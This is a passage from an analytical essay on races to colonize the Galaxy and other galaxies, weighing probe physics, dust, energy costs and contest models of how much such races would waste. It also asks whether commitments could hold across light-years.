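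Chance would matter at least as much among probes as among beetles, since each of Hanson's colonies starts from a single probe. Traits with almost no effect on speed could therefore spread at the front by chance. The patient settlers' instruction is such a trait if it slows a probe as little as Shulman guesses. Biologists expect a gene with no effect on fitness to have a chance of taking over equal to its initial share of the population. By the same reasoning, if patient settlers made up 30 per cent of the early frontier, they should keep about 30 per cent of it on average, though luck might give whole regions to either group.

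Finally, settlers might foresee where their expansion is heading and decide to stop, which toads cannot do. Patient settlers could also copy a faster rival's methods once they understood them, whereas ordinary bacteria could not copy the hyperswarmers that overtook them. Designers could even work out the fastest sustainable strategy before launch and build it into every probe. The frontier would then move at full speed from the start, so selection could not make it any faster.

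## How long the race lasts and how much speed energy can buy

Selection has fewer generations in which to work when hops are long. A lineage making the 34.5-light-year hops of the worked example needs about 2,900 generations to cross the Galaxy, while probes that flew straight to their final targets would need only one or two.

### What sets the length of a hop

In the worked example, a probe flies 5 light-years on average before something destroys it. If tougher construction or emptier space increased that distance, colonies would still do best to build for 191 years before launching, but their hops would lengthen in proportion. The last column of the table shows how far a lineage that sets aside a tenth of its resources trails the leaders by the time the leaders have crossed the Galaxy.

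| Average distance a probe survives (light-years) | Best hop (light-years) | Generations to cross the Galaxy | Frontier speed | Lag (light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.5 | 2,900 | 0.133c | 1,100 |
| 50 | 345 | 290 | 0.392c | 330 |
| 500 | 3,450 | 29 | 0.487c | 41 |
| 5,000 | 34,500 | 3 | 0.499c | 4 |

With the most fragile probes, the lineage that sets aside a tenth ends up more than 30 hops behind. With the most durable probes, it makes the same three hops as the leaders and arrives about eight years after them, so it loses only the stars that rivals reach in that time.

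The frontier in the bottom row moves nearly four times as fast as the one in the top row, so lineages that could make long flights would leave the others behind. Competition therefore favours longer hops, which reduce the number of generations over which it can act.

Hanson rules out the extreme case by assuming that nobody will build a probe that can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a scheme that relies on voyages up to 13,000 times as long.

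### One launch for every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether a civilization could begin settling every galaxy within its reach from a single solar system. Their probe carries a replicator that lands and copies itself. It weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They point out that an acorn weighing as little as a gram can use sunlight to build a tree that makes more acorns. Their cautious upper limit for the replicator's mass is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

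The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Miners start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to throw material into orbit, where factories turn it into collectors. The new collectors beam power back to the mine, which speeds up the digging. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place, and at that pace the miners would use up the planet in 31 years.

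Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, which need to carry fuel only for braking. The last column of the table shows how long the whole swarm would have to power the launches.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Mass of a probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
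| Nuclear fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

With a 500-tonne replicator, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years instead of six hours, which is still brief compared with the flights.

When a replicator reaches its galaxy, it builds its own swarm and sends probes to almost every star there at about the same time. Nearly every star is then only two or three generations from home. Armstrong and Sandberg reply to Hanson that so few generations give colonies little opportunity to evolve into the frontier settlers he describes. They add that such an expansion would be easier for the home civilization to control.

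Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"*, also considers travel between galaxies at a tenth of light speed feasible. About 500 galaxies like the Milky Way lie within a billion years' travel at that speed.

### What would decide between short and long flights

Much depends on how many large dust grains lie in a probe's path. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a probe that folds down to a cross-section of one square centimetre and can survive the energy of a grenade blast. At 0.99c, a grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across would destroy it. From estimates of the dust between galaxies, they calculate that one probe in 31 would survive the longest flight, about 13 billion light-years, and they round the number of launches up to 40. The death rate in the worked example is about 800 million times higher than theirs.

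Space is much dustier inside a galaxy than between galaxies. Sandberg's *Space races* uses a density for interstellar dust about 600 million times the figure that he and Armstrong used for the larger grains between galaxies. If the mix of grain sizes were the same in both places, the folded probe would have a 15 per cent chance of being destroyed in each light-year, close to the 18 per cent in the worked example.

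The mix of dust grains probably differs. Standard models of interstellar dust contain almost no grains large enough to destroy such a probe. If they are right, dust would hardly limit the length of a hop. Sandberg notes that more recent results suggest a larger share of heavy grains than those models allow. The best hop within the Galaxy could therefore be a few dozen light-years or many thousands, and better measurements of dust would help settle which.

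Sending more probes can make up for losses only when fatal grains are few. If a probe meets an average of n fatal grains on its route, a colony must launch about eⁿ probes for one to arrive. That is about 3 probes when n is 1, 150 when n is 5, and nearly 500 million when n is 20. Sandberg concludes that a journey tends to be either fairly safe or practically impossible.

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. They write that ten times as many large grains would make it hard to travel beyond the Local Group. But by their own formula, a galaxy a billion light-years away would then need only 13 launches, although each of the farthest galaxies would need a hopeless 7 × 10¹⁴ or so. They also accept that dust near the Sun might prevent a direct launch, and suggest staging points some 10,000 light-years outside the Galaxy, which would add a generation.

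A probe must also still work when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a craft that can lie dormant between stars could probably do so between galaxies. But suppose an internal fault destroys a dormant probe once in a million years on average. About one probe in 14,000 would fail on a 69-year flight. On a flight of five million years to the nearest large galaxy, only one in 150 would survive, and on a flight of a billion years none would. Colonizers could not rule out a fault that rare from their experience with short flights, so Hanson's assumption may hold even if dust is harmless.

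### Reasons to stop on the way

Even where a direct flight is possible, a probe can sometimes reach more territory by stopping. As the universe expands, a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at 0.5c that never fires its engines again can reach galaxies about 4 billion light-years away. Stuart Armstrong calculated for *Space races* that stopping every billion years to regain the original speed extends this range by 86 per cent, to 7.5 billion light-years, which multiplies the reachable volume by more than six. Stopping continually would extend the range by 90 per cent. At 0.8c, stops extend the range by about 60 per cent, and at 0.99c by at most 14 per cent.

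The number of generations depends on where the probes stop. If they stopped once every billion years, a lineage would need about fifty generations to cover most of the distance. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) instead assume that settlers hop from galaxy to galaxy and regain full speed each time. With hops of 2.5 million light-years, a lineage would need 3,000 generations to cover 7.5 billion light-years, the same number it takes to cross the Milky Way in the worked example. Building time hardly matters over such hops, so selection would act on flight speed.

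The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* argues that dormant probes could lose a galaxy to competitors that start later. A single dormant probe that reaches a new galaxy still has to settle it, which can take 50,000 years or more. A hypothetical craft that gathers material and copies itself in flight would arrive as a fleet across the whole galaxy at once. Even if this craft started 10,000 years later, it could claim most of the galaxy before the dormant probe's descendants had spread.

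A commenter replied that a craft collecting material must either accelerate it to the craft's own speed or stop and start again. Detours also take time. A probe flying at 0.999c loses its advantage over one flying straight at 0.99c if detours lengthen its route by more than 0.9 per cent, equivalent to flying about 8 degrees off course on each leg. The author accepted that collecting material takes a great deal of energy, and suggested that probes would then compete mainly to make as few stops as possible, which would again reduce the number of generations.

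### What energy buys

The energy of a fast probe depends on its Lorentz factor,

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

which is 1 for a craft at rest, 2 at 0.87c and about 7 at 0.99c, and grows without limit as the speed approaches c. A probe of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc².

In *Space races*, Sandberg supposes that a civilization has matter of total mass R, makes a share f of it into probes and converts the rest into energy with no losses. The energy available is then (1 − f)Rc², and accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)fRc². Setting the two equal gives

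γ − 1 = (1 − f)/f, so γ = 1/f

and, from the definition of γ,

v = c√(1 − f²)

A civilization that turns half its matter into probes can launch them at 0.87c. It can turn only 14 per cent into probes if it launches them at 0.99c, and only 4.5 per cent at 0.999c.

| Increase in speed | Kinetic energy multiplies by | Years saved per 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c to 0.2c | 4.1 | 5,000 |
| 0.5c to 0.8c | 4.3 | 750 |
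| 0.99c to 0.999c | 3.5 | 9 |
| 0.999c to 0.9999c | 3.3 | 0.9 |

Whether saving nine years per 1,000 light-years is worthwhile depends on the length of the hop. Over 34.5 light-years, increasing speed from 0.99c to 0.999c saves about four months. If launch energy were the only resource a probe required, a colony in the worked example would have to grow for another 36 years to supply the extra energy. Over 2.5 million light-years, the same increase in speed saves about 23,000 years, which could easily decide a race from one galaxy to another.

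A planner can save energy by sending slower probes to nearer targets so that they all arrive together. Sandberg calculates that 27 per cent of the mass can then go into probes even if the farthest ones fly at almost the speed of light.

### Braking, dust and radiation

A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel for the whole flight. If the exhaust leaves at speed u, the probe's launch mass is

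payload × exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

where artanh(v/c), the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is about 0.55 at half the speed of light and 2.65 at 0.99c. Because this quantity is in the exponent, a weak rocket soon becomes useless. To stop a 30-gram replicator from 0.99c, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, an antimatter-powered probe would need a launch mass of 3.2 kilograms. A fusion-powered one would need 1.3 billion tonnes, and a fission-powered one about one and a half times the mass of Jupiter.

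Braking also increases the energy needed for the last gains in speed. At 0.999c, the antimatter-powered probe would have a launch mass of about 24 kilograms, 7.6 times its launch mass at 0.99c. Each kilogram would need 3.5 times as much energy, so the launch would take about 27 times as much energy in total. A craft might avoid this by braking with a magnetic sail, which pushes against a galaxy's magnetic field. For probes sent to the most distant galaxies, the expansion of the universe would do much of the braking.

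Dust sets a speed limit that depends on a probe's mass. Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact with more energy than it takes to break all its chemical bonds, which is about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. That gives

γ_max = 1 + (66 MJ/kg × probe mass)/(grain mass × c²)

For a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, which Sandberg considers a plausible hazard, the speed limit is 0.63c for a 1-kilogram probe, 0.97c for a 10-kilogram probe and 0.9995c for a 100-kilogram probe. These limits are generous, since a probe would probably stop working long before every bond broke. Heavier probes can fly faster through dust, but they take more energy to launch.

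Interstellar gas is a further obstacle because it hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation. Each square metre of the probe's front receives about 46 kilowatts at 0.87c and 150 kilowatts at 0.94c. By Sandberg's formula, it receives about 1.2 megawatts at 0.99c and 13 megawatts at 0.999c. A long, thin probe heats up less. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at 0.997c, but a needle one metre long with a cross-section of one square centimetre would not get that hot until 0.99995c. Fast protons can also damage the probe's structure, though a thick shield might prevent this at moderate speeds.

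*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) expects all ambitious civilizations to meet much the same practical speed limit, because they all face the same physics. If rival lineages have all reached that limit, none can gain by using more energy to fly faster, and patient settlers can keep up without sacrificing more. Carlsmith mentioned people who were optimistic for this reason. The calculations support them for short hops, where the gains from more speed become trivial well before the limit. Between galaxies, rivals could have reason to use a lot of energy to go faster until they reach it.

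### Races between groups from the same home

Sandberg applies his speed formulas to two groups that leave the same place at the same time and want the same stars. If they have equal technology and each knows what the other is doing, the richer group wins by sending probes of the same mass to the same targets and using its extra resources to make them faster.

A group with a quarter of its rival's resources could still win a few targets by sending a tenth as many probes, each with more energy than the rival's. If the richer group finds out, it can put more energy into its own probes to those targets and win them back, although it may have to neglect other targets for a while. The poorer group therefore depends on secrecy or on choosing its targets at random. Once both groups have reached the speed limit, extra resources no longer help either one arrive first, and the outcome depends on luck.

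Greed for distant targets can cost the richer group its lead. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and launches at once for targets 200 light-years away. Its probes fly at 0.83c and arrive after 240 years. The other group can manage only 0.55c, which would take about 360 years, so it first spreads to nearby stars and collects their resources. The time until it reaches the distant targets is

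T = t + (200 light-years)/v(t)

where t is the time spent gathering and v(t) the speed that the gathered resources allow. Space in this example contains 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. After 12 years the group has spread over a sphere 6.6 light-years in radius and controls nearly five solar systems, enough to launch at about 0.985c. It arrives after 214 years in all, 26 years ahead of its rival. If it gathers for less than 7 years, its probes are too slow to win, and if it gathers for more than 40, they start too late.

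The calculation assumes that the group can use new resources immediately. Sandberg and Armstrong had earlier estimated that converting them takes about 40 years. With that delay the group would lose, because even light takes 200 years to cover the distance. A 40-year delay would hardly matter over two million light-years. The richer group, whose probes were faster, could also have avoided defeat by claiming the nearby stars first.

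A group can also prepare by waiting for better engines. If a delay of d years raises the speed from v₁ to v₂, it pays over a distance L when

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Near the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay over a billion light-years. Over a hop of 34.5 light-years, the same gain makes up for a delay of only about one second. Waiting to launch a faster ship is therefore far more worthwhile for long voyages than for short hops. The review *SETI in 2022* (2024) summarizes a related point by Smith, that the first probe to reach a system might be the most advanced one and not the first to leave.

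Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology has stopped improving. The richer group would then win as before, so the poorer one would be tempted to launch early and in secret.

### Rivals from another origin

A singleton can prevent races within its own civilization but not with civilizations that arose elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a singleton with no use for the universe might settle it first, in case others took the galaxies and used them against it. It would expect other civilizations to reason the same way. Armstrong and Sandberg think claiming the galaxies first would always be the safest choice, since the launch takes so few resources.

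A slower civilization loses less in such a race than in Hanson's, where a slower lineage can lose everything ahead of it. Two civilizations that start far apart expand towards each other, and each keeps what it has claimed before they meet. If they are 550 million light-years apart, start together and advance at nearly the speed of light, they meet halfway. If one of them starts a million years late, its frontier stops half a million light-years short of the midpoint. Even with rivals at that distance on every side, it would lose only about half a per cent of its volume. If it started on time but expanded 1 per cent more slowly than its rivals, it would lose about 1.5 per cent. A united civilization would therefore have a reason to be fast, but little reason to ruin what it already held for a tiny gain in speed.

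The race can still favour aggressive civilizations. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) argues that those whose frontiers move almost as fast as their spacecraft will come to control most resources, leaving less for those that spread only under population pressure. This does not require thousands of generations or any inherited differences within a civilization, because civilizations that start slow claim less.

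The more common rival civilizations are, the closer the nearest one is likely to be. Sandberg calculates that it is typically about 0.55 × λ^(−1/3) away, where λ is the number of civilizations per unit volume. (He introduces λ as a rate per volume of spacetime, but the formula treats it as a density in space.) With one civilization in every cube a billion light-years on a side, the nearest would be about 550 million light-years away. If civilizations were a thousand times as common, it would be about 55 million light-years away.

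Sandberg advises a civilization that knows λ to concentrate on targets at about this distance. Nearer targets are probably still free, but there are few of them, and someone else will probably have claimed more distant ones before a probe arrives. If rivals are so rare that the typical distance exceeds the reachability horizon, there is no race.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that we could meet expanding civilizations in about 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A front moving at nearly the speed of light in hops of 2.5 million light-years would go through roughly 80 to 800 generations before such a meeting, so selection would have fewer generations to act than in a crossing of the Galaxy by short hops.

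Hanson and colleagues base this on the date of humanity's appearance, the number of unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligent life, and the absence of visible alien territory. Fast fronts are hard to see coming because they arrive soon after their own light. Of the civilizations whose light could have reached us by now, the share whose settlers would also have arrived is v³, where v is the settlers' speed as a fraction of light speed. That is an eighth at 0.5c and 97 per cent at 0.99c. Because we see no expanding civilizations, Hanson and colleagues infer that any that exist move at more than about three quarters of the speed of light.

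Olson and Ord use the self-indication assumption to reach a different estimate of speed. This is the disputed principle that we should reason as though we were chosen at random from all possible observers. Slow fronts leave more room for civilizations like ours to appear, so on this assumption the probability of each maximum speed should be divided by the cube of that speed. Someone who initially thought 0.1c and 0.9c equally likely would then favour 0.1c by 729 to 1. A search that found no alien territory would move the estimate back towards higher speeds, because slow fronts should be easier to see.

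An empty sky is weaker evidence if expansion is hard to detect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industries could spread without a visible frontier. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise think an expanding civilization could hide fairly easily, for instance by building only one Dyson swarm in each galaxy.

The density of rivals is even less certain than their speed. Olson and Ord consider appearance rates for civilizations like ours that differ by a factor of 10¹¹⁰. If a civilization considers every order of magnitude of λ equally likely, Sandberg's rule gives each distance r a priority proportional to 1/r. The civilization would then put as much effort into targets between 10 and 100 million light-years away as into those between 100 million and a billion.

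## How much of the resources a race would use up

Hanson argues that the settlers who race hardest will come to dominate the frontier. The claim that they will destroy most of what they reach is separate, although the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests it. The difference came up in an online discussion of strategy stealing, where Wei Dai argued that an open race could be very wasteful and several others doubted it.

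One participant, apparently Toby Ord, wrote that he used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the Galaxy's resources. After looking into the question, he lowered the probability to about 30 per cent. He pointed out that Hanson's papers contain no estimate of the fraction lost, which could be less than a millionth. Ord had missed this himself because of the suggestive title, and he thought most people who knew the papers had missed it too. Hanson even predicts "large quiet regions with vast unused resources" in the abstract of the 1998 paper.

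### What a racing colony spends

Hanson's settlers put everything their colony has built into the next launch, but that may be a tiny part of their star system. In the worked example, a colony launches 1,000 probes at half the speed of light. If each weighs 15 tonnes, like Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe, the energy needed to accelerate them all equals what the Sun gives off in about half a millisecond. The probes and their energy together amount to less than one part in 10²³ of the Sun's mass. A real launch would be much less efficient, and the factories would weigh more than the probes. But even if the total were a trillion times larger, nearly all of the system would remain.

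The total loss also depends on what happens after the frontier has passed. In 1998, Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that each region would concentrate its resources on its border, so the interior might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

### Starlight and the mass of stars

Ord arrives at the figure of less than a millionth by assuming that racers use most of the starlight emitted during the race. That is a small part of the light the stars will ever emit, and a much smaller part of the energy in their mass. By E = mc², the Sun's mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, and the Sun radiates about seven parts in 10¹⁴ of that each year. The table applies this rate to a star that shines like the Sun for 10 billion years.

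| What the racers burn | Share of the star's lifetime light | Share of its mass-energy |
|---|---|---|
| All its light for 191 years, the building time in the worked example | 0.000002% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| All its light for 750,000 years, the time to cross the Galaxy | 0.0075% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All its light for 10 billion years | 100% | 0.07% |
| The star itself, converted entirely into energy | 100% | 100% |

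The light in the first two rows would have escaped into space anyway if nobody had settled the system. Racers could use up every planet, asteroid and comet in the solar system and still leave more than 99.8 per cent of its mass, which is in the Sun. Those smaller bodies might be worth more than their share of the mass, since their metals are easier to extract than a star's.

To waste most of a system's mass-energy, racers would have to consume its star quickly. A colony that converted a star like the Sun into energy within 191 years would release as much power as 77 billion Suns, comparable to the output of a large galaxy, and would need some way to use that power without being vaporized. Ord doubts that a race for speed would waste most of the value, partly because it is hard to consume a star's long-term energy quickly.

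Wei Dai thinks settlers might turn matter into energy by feeding it into small black holes and collecting the radiation. In theory, a black hole slowly turns its mass into radiation, and smaller ones do so faster.

Another participant objected that most of the matter in the universe lies between the starting point and the farthest reaches, so the frontier would be far away by the time settlers had landed in the middle and begun harvesting. Wei Dai replied that the objection assumes either very long direct flights or very slow harvesting. If settlers could not usefully aim farther than about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, colonies in the middle would still have attractive targets at the edge of their range.

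### A contest for a second galaxy

Wei Dai first supported his view with the steep energy requirements of travel near light speed, but he conceded that this was not conclusive. He then offered a simple model in which speed plays no part. Players A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. A spends an amount a from its half and B spends b. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending, so A ends up with

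(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

Spending a little more reduces the first term by the amount spent and increases the second at the rate b/(a + b)². A should stop when the two are equal:

b/(a + b)² = 1

The players are in the same position, so a = b, which gives 1/(4a) = 1 and a = 0.25. If B spends 0.25, A ends up with 0.69 galaxies if it spends 0.1, 0.75 if it spends 0.25, and 0.72 if it spends 0.4.

The two players use up half of the first galaxy and split the second equally, so each finishes with 0.75 galaxies. If neither had spent anything, they could have split the second galaxy the same way and finished with 1 each. Peace isn't stable in this model, because if one player spends nothing, the other can take the whole second galaxy by spending very little.

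More is wasted if one player is a locust, because a locust uses up its whole half-galaxy. A patient player's best reply is to use about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the second galaxy. Together they use up about 0.71 of a galaxy, and the patient player finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy.

### How much extra effort helps

Economists call this kind of competition a Tullock contest, and they usually allow extra effort to have diminishing returns. Suppose that n players compete for a prize worth V, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to the power r. If everyone spends c, each player's condition for stopping becomes

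rV(n − 1)/(n²c) = 1

Each player therefore spends rV(n − 1)/n², and together they spend

r × (n − 1)/n × V

Wei Dai's model is the case with n = 2 and r = 1. The formula holds as long as r is at most n/(n − 1). Above that value, the players would lose more than they gained, so they would do better to stay out.

Doubling one's spending multiplies the odds of winning by 2ʳ. The second column of the table shows the chance of winning for a player who spends twice as much as a single rival.

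| r | Chance of winning with double the spending | Share of the prize burned by 2 players | By 10 players | By 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1% |

A single owner has nobody to outspend, so the formula gives zero. It would still have to launch some probes, but these would use very little of its resources. According to *Space races*, one solar system's worth of mass and energy could send 5,400 tonnes of probes at 0.96c to each of the 10²² or so stars in the reachable universe.

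The amount wasted depends much less on the number of players than on r. Going from two players to a thousand at most doubles the waste, while reducing r from 1 to 0.01 cuts it a hundredfold. When r is 0.01, even a locust does little damage to its rival. The locust still burns its own half-galaxy, but a patient rival can use a quarter of one per cent of a galaxy and win about 49 per cent of the second galaxy.

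Wei Dai's conclusion therefore depends on his choice of r = 1. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who disagreed, thought that settlers could send an enormous number of probes at nearly maximum speed with a very small fraction of their resources. If so, using more would hardly help, and r would be close to zero. He wasn't very confident of this and hadn't looked into it seriously.

Another online commenter concluded from Hanson's argument that it would be better to avoid developing powerful space technology before a singleton forms. The case for waiting depends partly on r, because if r is tiny, many competing owners would waste almost as little as a single owner.

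### What speed alone would use up

When rivals compete on speed, r falls as their probes get faster. Suppose two rivals each send a 15-tonne lander 34.5 light-years to a system like ours, and each values all of that system's mass-energy. Suppose also that luck affects the flights, so that arriving a year earlier on average multiplies the odds of landing first by about 2.7. Near the speed of light, if the lander carries no fuel for braking, r is roughly the distance in light-years divided by γ². That gives 0.7 at 0.99c, 0.07 at 0.999c and 0.007 at 0.9999c.

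The rivals keep adding energy until the added energy is worth more than the extra chance of winning. The table shows where they would stop if dust and radiation set no limit. The rocket figures use the exhaust speeds in *Space races* and count fuel among the resources used.

| How the lander brakes | Lorentz factor at which rivals stop | r at that point | Share of the system each rival spends |
|---|---|---|---|
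| Without fuel, for instance with a magnetic sail | 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Rocket that turns matter perfectly into light | 4 million | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Fusion rocket | 116 | 0.0003 | 0.007% |
| Fission rocket | 4.5 | 0.07 | 1.7% |

Better brakes make the race much faster but much less wasteful. With fission rockets, the two rivals would burn about 3.5 per cent of the system, mostly as fuel for stopping. In every other case, they would burn less than 0.02 per cent. Dust would probably stop them long before they reached the highest speeds in the table.

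Sandberg's report also concludes that speed alone would waste little of what settlers could reach. He says one solar system could supply the energy to launch them at a Lorentz factor of 2. He expects the faint radiation left over from the early universe to become a serious obstacle at a Lorentz factor of 100 million. Even launching at that speed would take only about 100 million times as much energy, so it would use the resources of at most 100 million solar systems. That is about a thousandth of our galaxy, and the settlers could reach billions of galaxies.

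Ord adds that shielding gets harder at high speed, which further reduces the benefit of extra energy. Like Armstrong and Sandberg, he expects settlers to fill a galaxy in too few hops to evolve into locusts, though he thinks such evolution is more of a problem for settlement between galaxies.

### Probes as lottery tickets

Once rivals have reached the speed limit, they can still spend more by sending more probes. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. Suppose that each probe's arrival time varies by chance, in the same way and independently for both sides. Every probe is then equally likely to arrive first, so a group that sends 300 probes against a rival's 100 has a 75 per cent chance of winning. The chance is exactly proportional to the number sent, which means that r is 1, as in Wei Dai's model. (Sandberg gives the chance of winning as R₁/R₂, the ratio of the two groups' resources,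 but that ratio is really the odds.)

In *Space races*, Sandberg accepts that sending very large numbers of probes could use up any amount of resources. He thinks sending that many would be rational only if rivals at the speed limit were gambling in this way, or if the route were so dangerous that few probes would survive it.

Shared causes of delay would make extra probes less useful. If all of one side's probes leave from the same base and that base is a year late, every probe is a year late, and sending twice as many does not double the chance of winning. If one side's probes arrived within a few hours of each other but the two sides' bases launched years apart, r would be close to zero.

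Time also limits how many probes a colony can launch. In Wei Dai's model, each player can use up a quarter of a galaxy before the contest ends, but a real colony has to build its probes first, and probes that leave too late cannot win. If a colony relied on its star's light and devoted all of it to probes for 191 years, it would use only about one part in 77 billion of the star's mass-energy. The race would consume most of a system only if r were near 1 and settlers had a fast way to turn stars into probes.

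### Escorts and war

Wei Dai also expects settlers to send warships and escorts. A newly landed probe is an easy target because it has not yet built the defences that Hanson expects a developed oasis to have. Landing first may give little advantage if a rival's fleet arrives a month later. Both sides would then have reason to send armed ships with their landers, or to destroy each other's probes on the way.

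Fighting could be more wasteful than a lottery because a small advantage in numbers can be decisive. In 1916, the engineer Frederick Lanchester argued that when every member of a force can fire at every member of the other, its strength grows as the square of its numbers. As a rough illustration, suppose the odds of winning grow the same way, so that r = 2. By the formula above, two players would then use up resources equal to the whole prize, and neither would be better off than if it had not competed.

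Ord agrees that sending more and more spacecraft to win a battle for each new system could lead to the same waste as Hanson's race, though he doesn't know whether the argument works. He thinks we are quite ignorant on the subject and sees no strong arguments yet either way, but he considers extremely wasteful settlement plausible and well worth investigating.

Escalation would be less likely if nobody could profit from conquest. *Space races* assumes that claimed resources are safe from invaders, because a defender able to turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy everything it owns. An invader would gain nothing and lose what it spent on the attack, so it would make sense to attack only for some other purpose. But the threat protects a system only after its owner has built enough to carry it out, so the system is open to attack in the first years after landing. If the threat fails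 to deter an invader, carrying it out destroys the resources it was supposed to protect.

### Using resources too early

The share of value lost can differ from the share of mass burned. Wei Dai mentions that large black holes might make resources worth more per unit in larger quantities. A black hole's capacity to absorb entropy, the disorder that computing and other activities produce, grows with the square of its mass. If value grew the same way, burning half of a galaxy's mass would destroy three quarters of its value. Two owners who split the galaxy peacefully into halves and never pooled them would lose half of its value.

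The time at which settlers use resources could matter even more. Sandberg argues that most of their value lies in the far future, and that using them too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. He takes the figure from earlier work with Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, which concerns the energy needed for computing. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Empty space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If the universe goes on expanding at an accelerating rate, its temperature should eventually level off at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule saved until then would erase roughly 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today.

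In 2019, the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, writing with Hanson, disputed this reasoning. They argued that computers can already dispose of entropy by passing it to other matter that has room for more, so waiting for a colder universe would not let the same resources do more computing. If they are right, resources used for computing today would achieve about as much as resources saved, rather than 10³⁰ times less.

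If Sandberg is right, a race could waste almost all of a galaxy's value even when the racers use very little of it to expand. Using a millionth of the galaxy on probes loses a millionth of its value, however large the advantage of waiting. But if the race also leaves the owners afraid of losing what they have claimed, they may use it all immediately and get only 10⁻³⁰ of what they could have gotten by waiting.

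Sandberg therefore does not take his finding about speed to mean that settlement would be harmless. He writes that groups that spread far enough apart can no longer enforce agreements with one another, and *Space races* warns of major waste if they separate without ground rules or with bad ones.

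## Whether commitments and agreements can hold across light-years

A government can stop a launch by seizing the launcher. After launch, it has to catch the probe, and once the probe's descendants have settled a few dozen stars, people at home may not know where they all are. An agreement not to race therefore has to be in place early or depend on something other than punishment by the home government.

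### The crucial era

Hanson says that the crucial era for coordination starts when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. At that point, authorities around Earth can still punish people who leave against orders. Those people take the technology of the day with them, and while the economy around Earth is growing or innovating fast, richer pursuers with better craft can follow later. If the home economy kept doubling every fifteen years, it would be about a thousand times larger 150 years after the offenders left.

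The first missions would also be easy to overtake. Jordan Stone (2025), a doctoral student, points out in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that a mission launched in the next few decades would travel far slower than light, and that its settlers would probably be in no hurry to move on to another star.

The era ends as growth at the centre slows. Pursuers then have the same engines as the fugitives and gain nothing by waiting. Long-range weapons also become less useful, because distant colonists can evade them by moving unpredictably. Hanson writes that once enough colonists with sufficiently varied aims are far enough away, neither threats nor rewards from home can influence what they do at the frontier.

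This helps explain why he later expected central control and colonization to conflict. A government that wants to keep its authority has a reason to forbid interstellar settlement altogether, and anyone who wants to leave has a reason to go before the ban is firmly in place.

### Catching a fugitive

Sandberg's formula for worthwhile delays also shows how far a fugitive gets. If the fugitive flies at v₁ and a pursuer follows d years later at v₂, with both speeds as fractions of light speed, the pursuer draws level after

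L = d / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) light-years

| Fugitive's speed | Pursuer's speed | Head start (years) | Distance at which they meet (light-years) | Years since the fugitive left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.2c | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5c | 0.8c | 10 | 13 | 27 |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 10 | 1,100 | 1,110 |
| 0.999c | 0.9999c | 10 | 11,100 | 11,110 |

While technology is improving, a faster ship launched fifty years after a fugitive may overtake it before it reaches Epsilon Eridani, 10.5 light-years away. A fugitive travelling near the speed of light is much harder to catch. If a probe leaves at 0.99c, a radio message sent ten years later takes 990 years to reach it, so a ship launched with the message would catch the probe more than a thousand years after it left, however good the ship's engines. If both craft fly at the same top speed, the pursuer never catches up.

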